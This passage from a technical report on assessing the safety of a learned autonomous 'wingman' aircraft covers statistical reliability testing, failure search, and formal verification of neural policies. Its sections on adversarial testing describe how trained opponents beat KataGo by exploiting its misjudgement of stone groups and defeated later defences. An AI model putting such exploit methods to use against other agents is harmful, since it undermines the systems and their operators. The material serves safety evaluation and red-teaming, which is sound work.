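An assessor usually has some evidence to start with, which for the wingman may include the developers' simulator results, their experience with earlier aircraft, and proofs of some properties. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires the assessor to turn all this into a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, but the evidence is never detailed enough to justify one. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced, requires only the parts of the prior that the assessor can defend. The assessor then takes the most pessimistic result that any prior consistent with those parts would give.

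Suppose the assessor can defend one statement, that there is a probability θ that the failure rate is at or below a very low level ε. The limit to be shown is a higher rate, L. The worst prior consistent with the statement puts all of θ exactly at ε and all the rest just above L, where a bad policy is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After n clean sorties, the probability that the rate is within the limit is then at least

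θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − L)ⁿ]

For the wingman, L is one in 10,000, and ε could be one in 100,000. An assessor who starts out 80% sure of ε needs about 17,300 clean sorties to become 95% sure of L. One who starts at 90% needs about 8,300, and one who starts at 50% needs about 32,700, slightly more than the 30,000 from the simple bound. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that these worst-case priors, which allow the failure rate only two values, are cautious readings of the evidence and don't represent the assessor's actual beliefs.

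This large saving depends on the 90% prior, which itself has to be justified. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for learning from a developer's record. If n earlier products all met the requirement, an observer with no other knowledge should expect the next one to meet it with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight agents that met the requirement would therefore justify 90% for the ninth, provided that all nine are alike. But the requirement here is a failure rate of one in 100,000, and showing by testing that the eight earlier agents met it would have taken about 300,000 sorties per agent without a failure. The method prevents an assessor from claiming more than the prior supports, but it doesn't provide evidence for the prior.

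The detail in the test records matters too. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied software that watches a self-driving car and decides whether to intervene. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They found that records which count failures without giving their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. The wingman's developers should therefore record which rule each failure broke and in what situation.

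### Importance sampling

In a simulator, the team can choose how often each situation arises. It can make dangerous situations common and then correct the result for their increased frequency, a technique called importance sampling.

Suppose severe gusts occur in one sortie in 1,000, the wingman breaks a rule in 10% of those sorties, and it never fails otherwise. Its true failure rate is one in 10,000. In 10,000 ordinary simulated sorties, the team should expect severe gusts in about ten and a failure in about one, with a 37% chance of seeing no failures.

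Now the team sets the simulator to produce severe gusts in half of all sorties. In 10,000 sorties it sees about 5,000 with gusts and 500 failures. Gusts were 500 times more common than in reality, since 0.5 is 500 times 0.001, so each failure counts as 1/500 of a failure. The estimate is

500 × (1/500) / 10,000 = 1 in 10,000

which is correct. The typical error is about 4% of the estimate, and ordinary simulation would need more than five million sorties to match it.

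The gain depends on knowing which situations are dangerous. Suppose the wingman also fails in one calm sortie in 20,000, for a reason nobody has thought of. The new test contains only about 5,000 calm sorties, so it has a 78% chance of missing this failure. If it does, the team would report a failure rate of about one in 10,000 with great precision, when the true rate is about 50% higher. A deliberate search for failures may help by revealing which situations to make more common in the test.

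The correction also depends on the figure used for how often gusts occur. If gusts actually occur in one sortie in 200, the wingman fails about five times as often as estimated, and simulating more sorties won't reveal the mistake. Salako and Muhammad therefore list validated simulation models among the things this kind of accelerated testing may need.

### Sequential test designs

A test of fixed length keeps the team flying a bad policy after the answer is clear. A sequential design sets rules in advance for stopping early. Butler and Finelli describe the two errors that any test plan must control, rejecting a good system and accepting a bad one. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test controls both by comparing, after each sortie, how well the results fit an unacceptable failure rate and an acceptable one.

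Suppose the bad rate is one in 10,000, the good rate is one in 100,000, and the team accepts roughly a 5% chance of each error. The team keeps a running ratio that starts at 1. Each clean sortie multiplies the ratio by 0.9999/0.99999, which lowers it very slightly, and each failure multiplies it by 10. The team accepts the policy when the ratio falls to 1/19 and rejects it when the ratio reaches 19.

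A policy with no failures is accepted after about 32,700 sorties, and each failure adds about 25,600. The team rejects the policy if it fails a second time within the first 18,450 sorties, but never after only one failure. A policy that fails once in 1,000 sorties has its second failure after about 2,000 on average, so the team can usually reject it early and return to training.

The design therefore saves time mainly on bad policies and does not shorten the testing of good ones. It also works only if the team follows its stopping rules. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues that tests of self-driving cars in chosen traffic scenarios need a firmer basis for such rules and for estimating the risk that remains after testing.

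### When an estimate no longer applies

All these calculations assume that the test sorties are a fair sample of future sorties. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability always depends on its environment, and that in 1993 nobody knew how to predict it in one environment from tests in another. The simulated delivery drone's 20 successes in still air support a failure rate below about 14% only for still air, because the same policy failed in most of its runs in the strongest wind.

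Even when a test covers every condition, the measured failure rate depends on how often each condition occurs. Suppose the wingman fails once in 20,000 sorties in clear air and once in 500 in haze. If 1% of test sorties are hazy, the overall rate is about one in 14,400. In a region where 30% of sorties are hazy, the same aircraft fails about once in 1,600. The team can avoid this mismatch by reporting a separate rate for each condition, although each rate then needs its own long run of sorties.

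An opponent who adapts causes a different problem, because p can then change. Butler and Finelli note that their analysis becomes harder if the failure probability changes over time, since testers must then estimate it separately for each moment. They were considering changes during a mission, but an enemy who studies the wingman can also raise its failure probability from one month to the next, and testers cannot use past sorties, however many, to put an upper limit on the increase.

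The team can still claim that the wingman meets its limit against ten specific simulated opponents if it flies 30,000 sorties against each without a failure. That takes 300,000 sorties, which is feasible in simulation, but the claim doesn't cover any other opponent.

### How much evidence survives retraining

Retraining produces a new policy, which did not fly the earlier sorties. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary software repairs. A fix can introduce a new fault, which could be worse than the old one by any amount, and the only way they saw to gain confidence in the fix was to run the software for a long time without trouble. Retraining can change the policy's behaviour in every situation, so the count of failure-free sorties should return to zero unless the team has a specific reason to keep some of it.

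Test programmes for learned agents change their software often. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the X-62A team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The Air Force Research Laboratory describes updating agents from flight data and flying the new ones within hours. Frequent changes are a good way to improve an agent, but they leave each version with a very short test record, and one clean flight rules out only failure rates above 95%.

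Losing old results matters most for live flights, because in simulation the team can often fly another 30,000 sorties overnight. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) extends conservative Bayesian inference to this kind of problem. An assessor states the probability that the system is no worse after the change, and the method then gives the old results partial credit. In the paper's example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer driving, and the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. In that case, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. The credit levels off as the winter record grows.

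The exchange rate is best treated as a rough guide. For 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter ones, the paper gives a confidence of 84.4%. The worst-case formula above gives 82.7% for the same scenarios, and the belief about summer can't raise that figure without a winter record. The example also assumes that the car's software stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues name retraining as another change that casts doubt on old evidence, but they leave changes to the system for future work.

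For a retrained policy, the difficult step is justifying the belief that it is no worse than the original. *SafeAdapt* (2026) took agents that were safe in one task and retrained them on another, using two small grid games, Frozen Lake and Poisoned Apple. After ordinary retraining, the agents no longer acted safely in some critical situations of the first task, and on larger maps the chance of a completely safe run of that task fell to zero. When retraining was restricted to preserve safe actions in the critical situations, the agents remained fully safe in those situations. A developer who can restrict retraining in this way has grounds to carry over some evidence from before retraining, but only for the situations that the restriction covers.

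A second approach, off-policy evaluation, reweights the old runs. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take the action in a recorded run, that run counts double. This works for runs with few decisions, when the old policy sometimes tried the actions that the new one prefers. It breaks down over a long flight because the run's weight is the product of the ratios for every action. If the new policy were 0.1% more likely than the old one to take each of the 36,000 actions in an hour's flight, that flight would be counted more than four quadrillion times. *When Does Action Credit Need Updating?* (2026) reports that old runs can often still show which of two actions is better after an update, but that is a much narrower question than how often the new policy fails.

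A team that retrains a policy may also be tempted to try many versions and keep the one that tests best. Suppose 20 retrained policies each fail on 10% of sorties. Flying 29 sorties without a failure would normally support a failure rate below 10%, but there is about a 62% chance that at least one of the 20 policies will do so by luck. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) therefore calls for statistical corrections when developers select repeatedly among versions, and for separate records of the tests that guided improvement and those held back for independent assessment. For the wingman, the simplest precaution is to choose the version first and then test it on new sorties that were not used in its training or selection.

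## Searching for rare failures

If the wingman breaks a rule once in 10,000 sorties, it will break none in almost every sortie of a random test, and developers learn nothing from those sorties about what goes wrong when it does. They can instead search for failures, using the results of earlier runs to decide what to try next.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) measured how inefficient random testing is at finding rare failures. They trained agents at DeepMind to keep a simulated humanoid standing. After fewer than 300,000 training runs, a typical agent fell about once in 110,000 runs. A random test with as many runs as the training would still have had about a 6.5% chance of finding no falls, and a more usual test of 10,000 runs would have had a 91% chance of finding none.

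### Learning from the agent's earlier failures

A program could learn to predict which situations are dangerous, but it needs examples of failures to learn from, and a finished agent supplies hardly any. Uesato and colleagues took their examples from the agent's own training, when it was weaker and failed often. Their method has five steps:

1. During training, record how each run started, how far training had progressed, how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions, and whether the run ended in failure.
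2. Train a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure from any given start.
3. Draw a large number of random starts (10,000 for the humanoid) and score each with the network, which costs far less than simulating them.
4. Run the finished agent from the start with the highest score.
5. Repeat with a new draw until the agent fails.

For the humanoid, a start was a standing pose. The team also tested agents that drove a simulated racing car, where a start was the shape of the track and a failure was any collision with a wall. Random testing needed a median of 198 times as many runs as the predictor to find a crash, and 3,100 times as many to find a fall. The predictor cut the expected search time for the humanoid from 77 hours to six minutes, though training it took another 70 minutes.

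The predictor can also speed up an estimate of the failure rate through importance sampling. The team accepted each random start with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk, then corrected the estimate for this uneven selection. A start with a predicted risk of 4% had a 20% chance of being accepted, and one with a risk of 0.01% had a 1% chance. For the humanoid, the team needed 15,000 runs instead of 510,000 to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. This 34-fold reduction is much smaller than the reduction for finding one failure, because a good estimate requires examples of every common kind of failure.

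This approach assumes that the weak early agents fail in ways related to the finished one. Early versions of the wingman might hit the altitude floor because they level off too late, and the predictor would then correctly pick steep dives. But if the finished policy fails only late in a long formation flight, and the early versions never survived that long, the records contain no example of the failure. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the directed ones, which at worst doubles the number of tests needed to find a failure compared with random testing alone.

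### A second learner that looks for likely failures

Many failures depend on what happens during a flight rather than on how it starts. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) sets out in full a method for finding them. A second reinforcement learner controls the disturbances in the simulator, such as gusts or other pilots' manoeuvres, and tries to make the system fail. With enough freedom it could almost always succeed, for example by steering another aircraft into the wingman at the last second, so its reward favours disturbances that are likely to occur.

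At each step, the second learner chooses a disturbance x and receives a reward of log p(x | s), where p(x | s) is the probability of that disturbance in the current state s. If the run ends in a failure, the learner receives a large bonus. If not, it loses d, the miss distance, which for two aircraft is the smallest distance between them during the run. The miss distance lets the learner improve before it has found any failure, because it shows which of two runs without a failure came closer to failing. Once the learner has found a failure, it can raise its total reward only by finding a more likely path to failure.

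Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities. Suppose the wingman breaks its distance rule after three gusts that each have a probability of one in ten, or after one violent gust with a probability of one in 10,000. In base-10 logarithms, the three gusts add up to −3 and the violent one is −4, so the learner chooses the three, other things being equal. Adding the logarithms assumes that the gusts are independent, but real gusts tend to come together, so three in a row would be more likely than one in 1,000.

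The second learner works without access to the system's internal state. It can steer a simulator by choosing the seeds for the simulator's random numbers, and return to an earlier moment by replaying the same seeds. Lee and colleagues needed such a method because the US Federal Aviation Administration gave them prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision, as compiled software whose internal state they couldn't read. They counted an approach within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically as a near-collision.

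The team found near-collisions in 18 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters they searched, and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a timed comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling found none. The 18% is the share of searches that succeeded. It does not measure how often aircraft would nearly collide in service, because the team chose starting positions likely to lead to near-collisions and then steered the encounters towards them.

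Some of the three-aircraft cases came from a real design problem. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages, followed the same instruction and closed on each other without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem, so it is a useful check on the method, which found it without any hint of where to look.

### Training an opponent against a fixed policy

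An enemy, unlike a gust of wind, will try to defeat the agent. To prepare for this, testers can freeze the agent's policy and train an opponent to beat it. The best-known results come from the board game Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

Their opponent learned by playing many games against a frozen copy of KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the team had to be able to run KataGo on any position but didn't need to see its weights. An opponent that always loses learns little, so the team began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions and deeper search as the opponent improved.

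The first opponent tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. Its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. The team then added a rule that prevented the trick, and the opponent lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

So the team trained another opponent, this time against the patched version, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With ten million steps per move, which would take over an hour on a high-end home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

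This opponent plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by creating positions in which KataGo misjudges whether a large group of stones is safe. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until just before it loses the group. Neither KataGo's record against strong players nor these estimates revealed the flaw. People had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw. An expert pilot flying against the wingman could also miss such a flaw, because the pilot would be trying to fly well.

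### Whether retraining removes the weakness

After the attack, KataGo's developer began training it on the kind of positions that had beaten it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo. They also retrained KataGo and its opponent in turn for nine rounds. Each defence worked against the opponents it was designed for but lost to an opponent that the researchers trained or retrained afterwards.

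| Defence | Losses to the opponents it was designed for | Losses to a later opponent | Search steps per move against the later opponent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against ending the game early | 0 of 1,000 games | 95.7% | 4,096 | Wang and colleagues |
| Training on chosen positions, to May 2023 | 0 of 50 games | 47% | 4,096 | Wang and colleagues |
| Training on chosen positions, to May 2024 | None to the original opponent | 56% | 65,536 | Tseng and colleagues |
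| Nine rounds of retraining | A few per cent | 81% | 512 | Tseng and colleagues |

The rows can't be ranked against each other, because KataGo's search depth and the effort spent on each opponent differ. The last row is probably the most discouraging, because the new opponent used less than 5% of the computing that went into the defended program and won with another variation on the old weakness. Human players find these variations almost identical and equally easy to handle, but the network had learned to defend only against the ones it had encountered. Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program with a different type of network, and an opponent beat it in the same general way.

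The defences did help somewhat, because attacks on the retrained program at deep search needed more computing than attacks on the original. Wang and colleagues had suggested that much more retraining might make attacks need too much computing to be practical, and these results don't rule that out. They also warned that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues, however, expected Go to be one of the easier settings for building a robust agent, because the programs are far better than people and an opponent has few legal moves. An enemy aircraft has many more possible moves than a Go opponent.

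Studies from 2025 and 2026 report improved robustness, but none reports an agent that withstands a determined opponent. In experiments for *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers froze policies from several training methods and trained an opponent against each until the opponent stopped improving. Policies that had practised against other learners were mostly harder to exploit than one that had trained alone, but opponents still learned to beat every one of them more than half the time.

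Ordinary contests between agents don't reveal these differences well. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) describes agents for a card game, Legends of Code and Magic, that were closely matched when they played each other but 28 points apart against a trained opponent. The paper attributes the gap to the search the more robust agent runs before each move. The opponent was trained only once for each agent, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

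An enemy can also take options away, as jamming or a closed corridor would for the wingman. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested agents in small games where an adversary could remove some of their available actions. In one family of poker games, the adversary's advantage over random removal grew from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. Further training did not restore the agents' performance. If this gap keeps growing in larger problems, tests with random disruption will increasingly understate what a deliberate opponent can do.

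Training an opponent takes a lot of computation, and each opponent may reveal only one weakness. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that uses less computation and searches for varied situations in which an agent does badly, without training an opponent. A team could use MADRID for a first survey and train opponents only for versions that are close to service.

### Checking what an agent predicts

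Some agents plan by predicting what will happen next, and testers can check those predictions even in games that the agent wins. In *Beyond Value*, partly funded by DARPA, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) adapted a checklist method from language software to test such predictions. Their agent played a strategy game in which two players buy units that march along two lanes towards the enemy's bases. Before each purchase, it predicted the results of possible moves two steps ahead.

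The testers write rules that the predictions should obey, and a database query finds every prediction that breaks one. A rule can cover a single predicted state, such as "no units of a type without a building that produces them". It can cover a change from one state to the next, such as "a base never regains health". Or it can require symmetry, so swapping the two lanes in the input should swap them in the prediction.

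The agent won 80% to 90% of its games against several other agents. Lam and colleagues examined a game it lost, which contained 103,520 predicted changes of state. The enemy's upper base regained health in 26,540 of them. Seven graduate students who had never seen the game then wrote 126 rules in two-hour sessions. Of these rules, 98 were correct, 12 usually held, and 16 were wrong. People can therefore write useful rules quickly, but someone has to check them.

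A broken rule shows that a prediction was wrong, but the agent may still have chosen a good action. The method also works only for agents that plan over states people can read, whereas the wingman's policy turns observations directly into commands without predicting states. Its developers could still use the symmetry rules. If they mirror a situation from left to right, the commanded turn should normally be mirrored too, and they could investigate any situation where it differs greatly.

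### Judging a found failure

A search might return hundreds of flights in which the wingman broke a rule, and the developers have to decide which matter. Some may be impossible outside the simulator. Lee and colleagues found a near-collision that began with the aircraft in positions they weren't sure real flights could reach. Uesato and colleagues guarded against this by taking the humanoid's starting poses from another agent's successful runs, so that it was possible to stay standing from each pose.

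A situation that could occur may still be too difficult for any controller to survive. In one of the three-aircraft encounters, an aircraft had another below it and a third closing from above, and it was unclear whether any instruction would have saved it. Adversaries that play alongside an agent can also produce uninformative failures by sabotaging the task. In experiments in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), an ordinary adversary drove every agent's score to zero in a coin-collecting game by collecting no coins itself. When the researchers required the adversary to act in its own interest, it exposed a real weakness in one agent, which assumed that others would always pass it clockwise. Training against such adversaries also produced more robust agents. Tests of the wingman need the same restriction, because having a simulated fighter pilot ram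 it reveals nothing about its policy.

Failures also differ in how likely they are. Adaptive stress testing gives each path a probability density, which can be used to rank failures but isn't an estimate of how often they would happen. Lee and colleagues judged many of the near-collisions they found to be extremely rare in practice. In some, an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated up or down towards another just before they passed, which pilots don't normally do. Such a case can have low priority in civil aviation, but an enemy could cause it on purpose. The wingman's developers therefore need to rank accidents by how often they would occur by chance, and hostile manoeuvres by how easily an enemy could perform them.

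The simulator may also have caused the failure or exaggerated it. The one used for ACAS X left out the early traffic alerts that make pilots aware of each other, so it made those sudden manoeuvres look more common than they are. Testers can replay a failure in a second simulator, or change details that shouldn't matter, such as the length of the time step. If the failure then disappears, the simulator is the likely cause. Simulators can also hide failures. The ACAS X tests used perfect sensors, so they could not reveal failures caused by sensor noise. Some faults will show up only in live flight.

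If the failure is real, the developers will probably retrain the policy and replay the flight. A successful replay shows only that the new policy handles that flight. When Uesato and colleagues replayed the starting conditions that had caused failures during training, one humanoid agent got through all of them but still fell from others. As with KataGo, the developers need to search the retrained policy for failures again to learn whether retraining removed the weakness or moved it elsewhere.

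They also need to know what the retraining made worse. Lee and colleagues built a version of their method that runs two systems side by side and rewards the second learner when only one of them fails. They compared ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it was designed to replace, in 2,700 encounters each way. ACAS X was safer overall, but they found 28 paths on which only ACAS X had a near-collision, along with 39 on which only TCAS did. The same comparison between the old and new wingman would direct the search at failures that the retraining introduced.

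### When a search finds nothing

If a search finds no failure, the developers know only that none turned up with that search method, budget and simulator. Lee and colleagues found no near-collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, and they could not tell whether none was possible or their search had missed one.

Such a result can be misleading, as it was in the nine rounds of Go retraining. Three of the retrained versions seemed much harder to beat than the others because the opponents trained against them did poorly. Tseng and colleagues trained the final opponent for longer, and it beat every version, including those three. They concluded that the earlier opponents had got stuck during training and that the three versions were no more robust than the last one.

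A search that finds no failures is more informative if testers have first tried it on a policy with a known weakness. If the search finds that weakness in an hour but finds nothing in the new policy after a week, the new policy probably doesn't have a weakness of the same kind, though only a proof could rule out every failure. The record should state which rules the search covered, which disturbances or opponents it allowed, and how much computing it used.

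### An enemy with longer to look

Developers have months to search for failures before the wingman enters service, but an enemy can search for years afterwards. As one measure of robustness, Tseng and colleagues propose the amount of computing needed to train an opponent that beats the agent. For the original KataGo, this was about 2,223 days on a single V100, a graphics chip from 2017, or about three weeks on a hundred of them, which any well-equipped state could afford.

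An attacker's chance of finding a failure depends on access to the policy as well as on computing power. The Go researchers could run KataGo as often as they liked, and an enemy who recovers a crashed wingman might be able to run its policy just as freely. The attack is harder without a copy. The opponent trained against KataGo won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other strong programs. But a Go expert on the team learned the opponent's method by studying the recorded games, and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Secrecy may therefore protect the wingman only until someone discovers a method that works, which enemy pilots could then learn from recordings.

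The enemy has disadvantages too. An attacker can simulate Go perfectly from its rules, but an enemy would have to model the wingman's flight and sensors, and a trick that works in the model might fail in the air. Each real attempt would also risk an aircraft. The developers still can't use these disadvantages to estimate how long the wingman will stay safe.

Developers can keep searching for weaknesses for as long as the policy is in service and replace it when they find a serious one, although each replacement needs new tests. They can also attach a date and a computing limit to their claim, for example that no opponent trained with up to 5,000 chip-days of computing had beaten this version by a given month. A commander could then ask whether the enemy has had more time or more computing than the developers did.

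## Proving properties of a learned policy

A proof shows that a learned policy satisfies a property in every situation in a defined set, including situations that nobody has simulated and those that an enemy would look for. A search for failures cannot show this, because it tries one situation at a time and always leaves some untried. But a proof covers only the set, the property and the model that the engineers wrote down, and for a large network or a long flight the computation may never finish.

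### One decision at a time

The easiest proofs concern single decisions. Engineers choose a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, then check whether any of those inputs leads to a forbidden output. For the wingman, the property might be that the policy never commands a descent when the aircraft is between 300 and 400 metres above the ground. Checking this requires no model of the aircraft, because the property concerns only what the policy commands.

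Most of the networks that engineers try to verify consist of many small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a simple function, usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU(3) is 3, for example, and ReLU(−3) is 0. A toy policy with two units could be

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

Here x measures how close the wingman is to its floor, rising from 0 at 400 metres to 1 at 300 metres. The output y is the climb command, so a negative y would mean a descent. The engineers want to prove that y is never negative.

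One way is constraint solving, in which a solver searches for a counterexample, here an x between 0 and 1 that makes y negative. It works through the cases in which each unit is on or off. The first unit always passes x through, because x is never negative. If x is at most 0.5, the second unit outputs zero, so y = x, which isn't negative. If x is above 0.5, both units are on and y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Neither case allows a negative y, so there is no counterexample. If there were one, the solver would return the exact input, and the engineers could replay it in the simulator.

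Another way is bound propagation, which pushes a whole range of inputs through the network:

1. x lies between 0 and 1, so ReLU(x) does too.
2. x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5.
3. The smallest possible y is therefore 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the largest is 1 − 0 = 1.

The true values of y always lie inside the computed range, so a range without negative numbers would have proved that y is never negative. The range from −0.5 to 1 doesn't prove this. It is too wide because the method doesn't account for both terms depending on the same x. Its lowest value combines the first term at x = 0 with the second at x = 1, but x can't have both values at once.

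Branch and bound fixes this by splitting the input range and bounding the output on each part. For x from 0 to 0.5, the second term is zero, so y lies between 0 and 0.5. For x from 0.5 to 1, the first term lies between 0.5 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so y lies between 0 and 1. Since y is never negative in either half, and the halves cover every input, the policy never commands a descent in this band.

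Splitting doesn't always work this quickly. The upper bound is still 1, although y never exceeds 0.5. On a piece of width w in the upper half, interval bounds give a maximum of 0.5 + w, so proving that y stays below 0.61 takes five pieces there, and no finite number would be enough to prove that y never exceeds 0.5. Modern tools avoid much of this splitting by carrying straight-line formulas in x through the network as well as numbers. In the upper half, x − (x − 0.5) simplifies to 0.5 without further splitting.

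### Why no method is always fast

The example with two units was easy for the solver because there were few cases to check. A network with n units that can each be on or off has up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. A good solver can skip most of them, but probably no method can do so for every network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that the problem is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in a large family called NP. Nobody knows a method that is always fast for these hardest problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

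Their proof turns a well-known logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause offers three alternatives, such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, one unit can check this clause:

1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

For each clause, the result is 1 if at least one alternative is true and 0 if none is. The network adds these results, and the total equals the number of clauses only if every clause holds. A few extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A tool that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach that total would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

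This result concerns the worst case, and networks trained for a real task may be much easier to verify. But it means developers can't promise in advance that a proof will finish, even for a true property.

### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested their method on ACAS Xu, which advises uncrewed aircraft on turns to avoid collisions. It is a version of ACAS X, the system Lee and colleagues had searched for near-collisions. ACAS Xu's designers had computed the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory in certified aircraft computers. They then trained 45 small networks, which together take up less than three megabytes, to imitate the table. The same proof methods apply to a policy learned by trial and error, though these networks did not learn that way.

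Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can give bad advice for inputs that fall between the tested ones.

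Katz and colleagues adapted a standard method for solving linear constraints. Their solver temporarily lets units break the ReLU rule as it adjusts the numbers, and repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit into its "on" and "off" cases only after repairing that unit five times. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

They tried ten properties, with mixed results:

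- When the other aircraft is directly ahead, the networks never advise "clear of conflict". The solver proved one version of this for all 42 networks tested, in about eight hours in total.
- When the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit. (A low score means good advice.) The solver proved this for 41 networks in about four and a half days, and ran out of time on the other four.
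- When the vertical separation is large, one network never advises a strong turn. The solver ran out of time.
- When the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", one network advises either "weak left" again or "clear of conflict". After about 11 hours, the solver found a counterexample. It confirmed a fault that had also appeared in simulations, and the team planned to retrain the network.

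All these results concern the advice. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show that an aircraft that follows the advice avoids a collision.

ACAS Xu has since become a standard test, and tools have improved greatly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools did on 186 checks of these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Three tools settled all 186, including the strong-turn property that the solver could not settle in 2017. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. Faster hardware helped, since all three tools used graphics processors.

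In the competition's main track, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 checks, or about 94%. That percentage depends heavily on which checks the organisers include. On 60 checks of image networks that included many hard cases, the same tool settled only 38. Marzari and colleagues find that many tools perform about equally well on ACAS Xu but differ widely on policies trained by reinforcement learning. A tool's success on ACAS Xu, with its five inputs and 300 units, is therefore weak evidence that it can handle the wingman's policy, which would need many more inputs and units.

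### From decisions to flights

Good single decisions don't guarantee a safe flight, so the engineers also need proofs about what happens over time. These need a model of the aircraft. Suppose the wingman is holding 400 metres above flat ground, and e is its height error in metres. Each second, the policy corrects half of the error and a gust g moves the aircraft by up to two metres:

e(next) = e − 0.5e + g, with g between −2 and 2

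If e starts between −10 and 10, it lies between −7 and 7 after one second and between −5.5 and 5.5 after two. The range then keeps shrinking towards −4 to 4. Each range is a reachable set, which contains every state the aircraft could be in at that time. The floor is 100 metres below the target height, so no reachable set comes near it.

A cruder calculation that treats the error and the correction as unrelated adds their ranges, ±10 and ±5, to a gust of ±2 and gets ±17 metres after the first second. The range keeps growing and reaches about ±102 metres after five seconds, which includes heights below the floor. The real aircraft would be within five metres of its target, but this calculation can no longer rule out a breach. Even good methods for computing reachable sets become looser as the flight gets longer, and splitting the sets to tighten them takes more computing time.

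With a certificate, the engineers can prove safety without following the flight second by second. For a barrier certificate, they look for a boundary with three properties: the aircraft starts inside it, every unsafe state is outside it, and no step can take the aircraft from inside to outside. In the example, an error of ten metres works as the boundary. If the error is at most ten metres, then one second later it is at most 0.5 × 10 + 2 = 7 metres, so the aircraft is still inside. The same argument applies to every later second, so the modelled aircraft never reaches the floor.

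A Lyapunov certificate shows that the aircraft returns to its target. It is a quantity that measures how far the aircraft is from the target and shrinks at each step. In still air, the size of the error is such a quantity because it halves every second. With gusts, the error still shrinks whenever it is above four metres.

A real aircraft has many more variables, and engineers can rarely guess a suitable formula. Instead, they can train a second network to act as the certificate, then prove that it meets the conditions in every state. They combine the certificate, the policy and the aircraft model into one large network and check it in the same way as a single decision. Marzari and colleagues point out that this moves the verification work elsewhere but doesn't remove it. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 12 checks on learned safety certificates for common control tasks with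 two to six variables. Six of the 12 certificates were wrong. The set includes early versions as well as fine-tuned ones, so this isn't a typical failure rate, but it shows that a trained certificate needs its own proof.

### Calculating the probability of a breach

Engineers can't guarantee that some properties hold in every case, because chance events could break them, but they can calculate the probability of a breach. Model checking, as Manganaris and colleagues describe it, explores every possible execution of a system with discrete states and either confirms that a property holds or returns an execution that breaks it. Its probabilistic form suits a policy in a Markov decision process. Once engineers freeze the policy, each state has only one action, so the model gives the probability of each next state.

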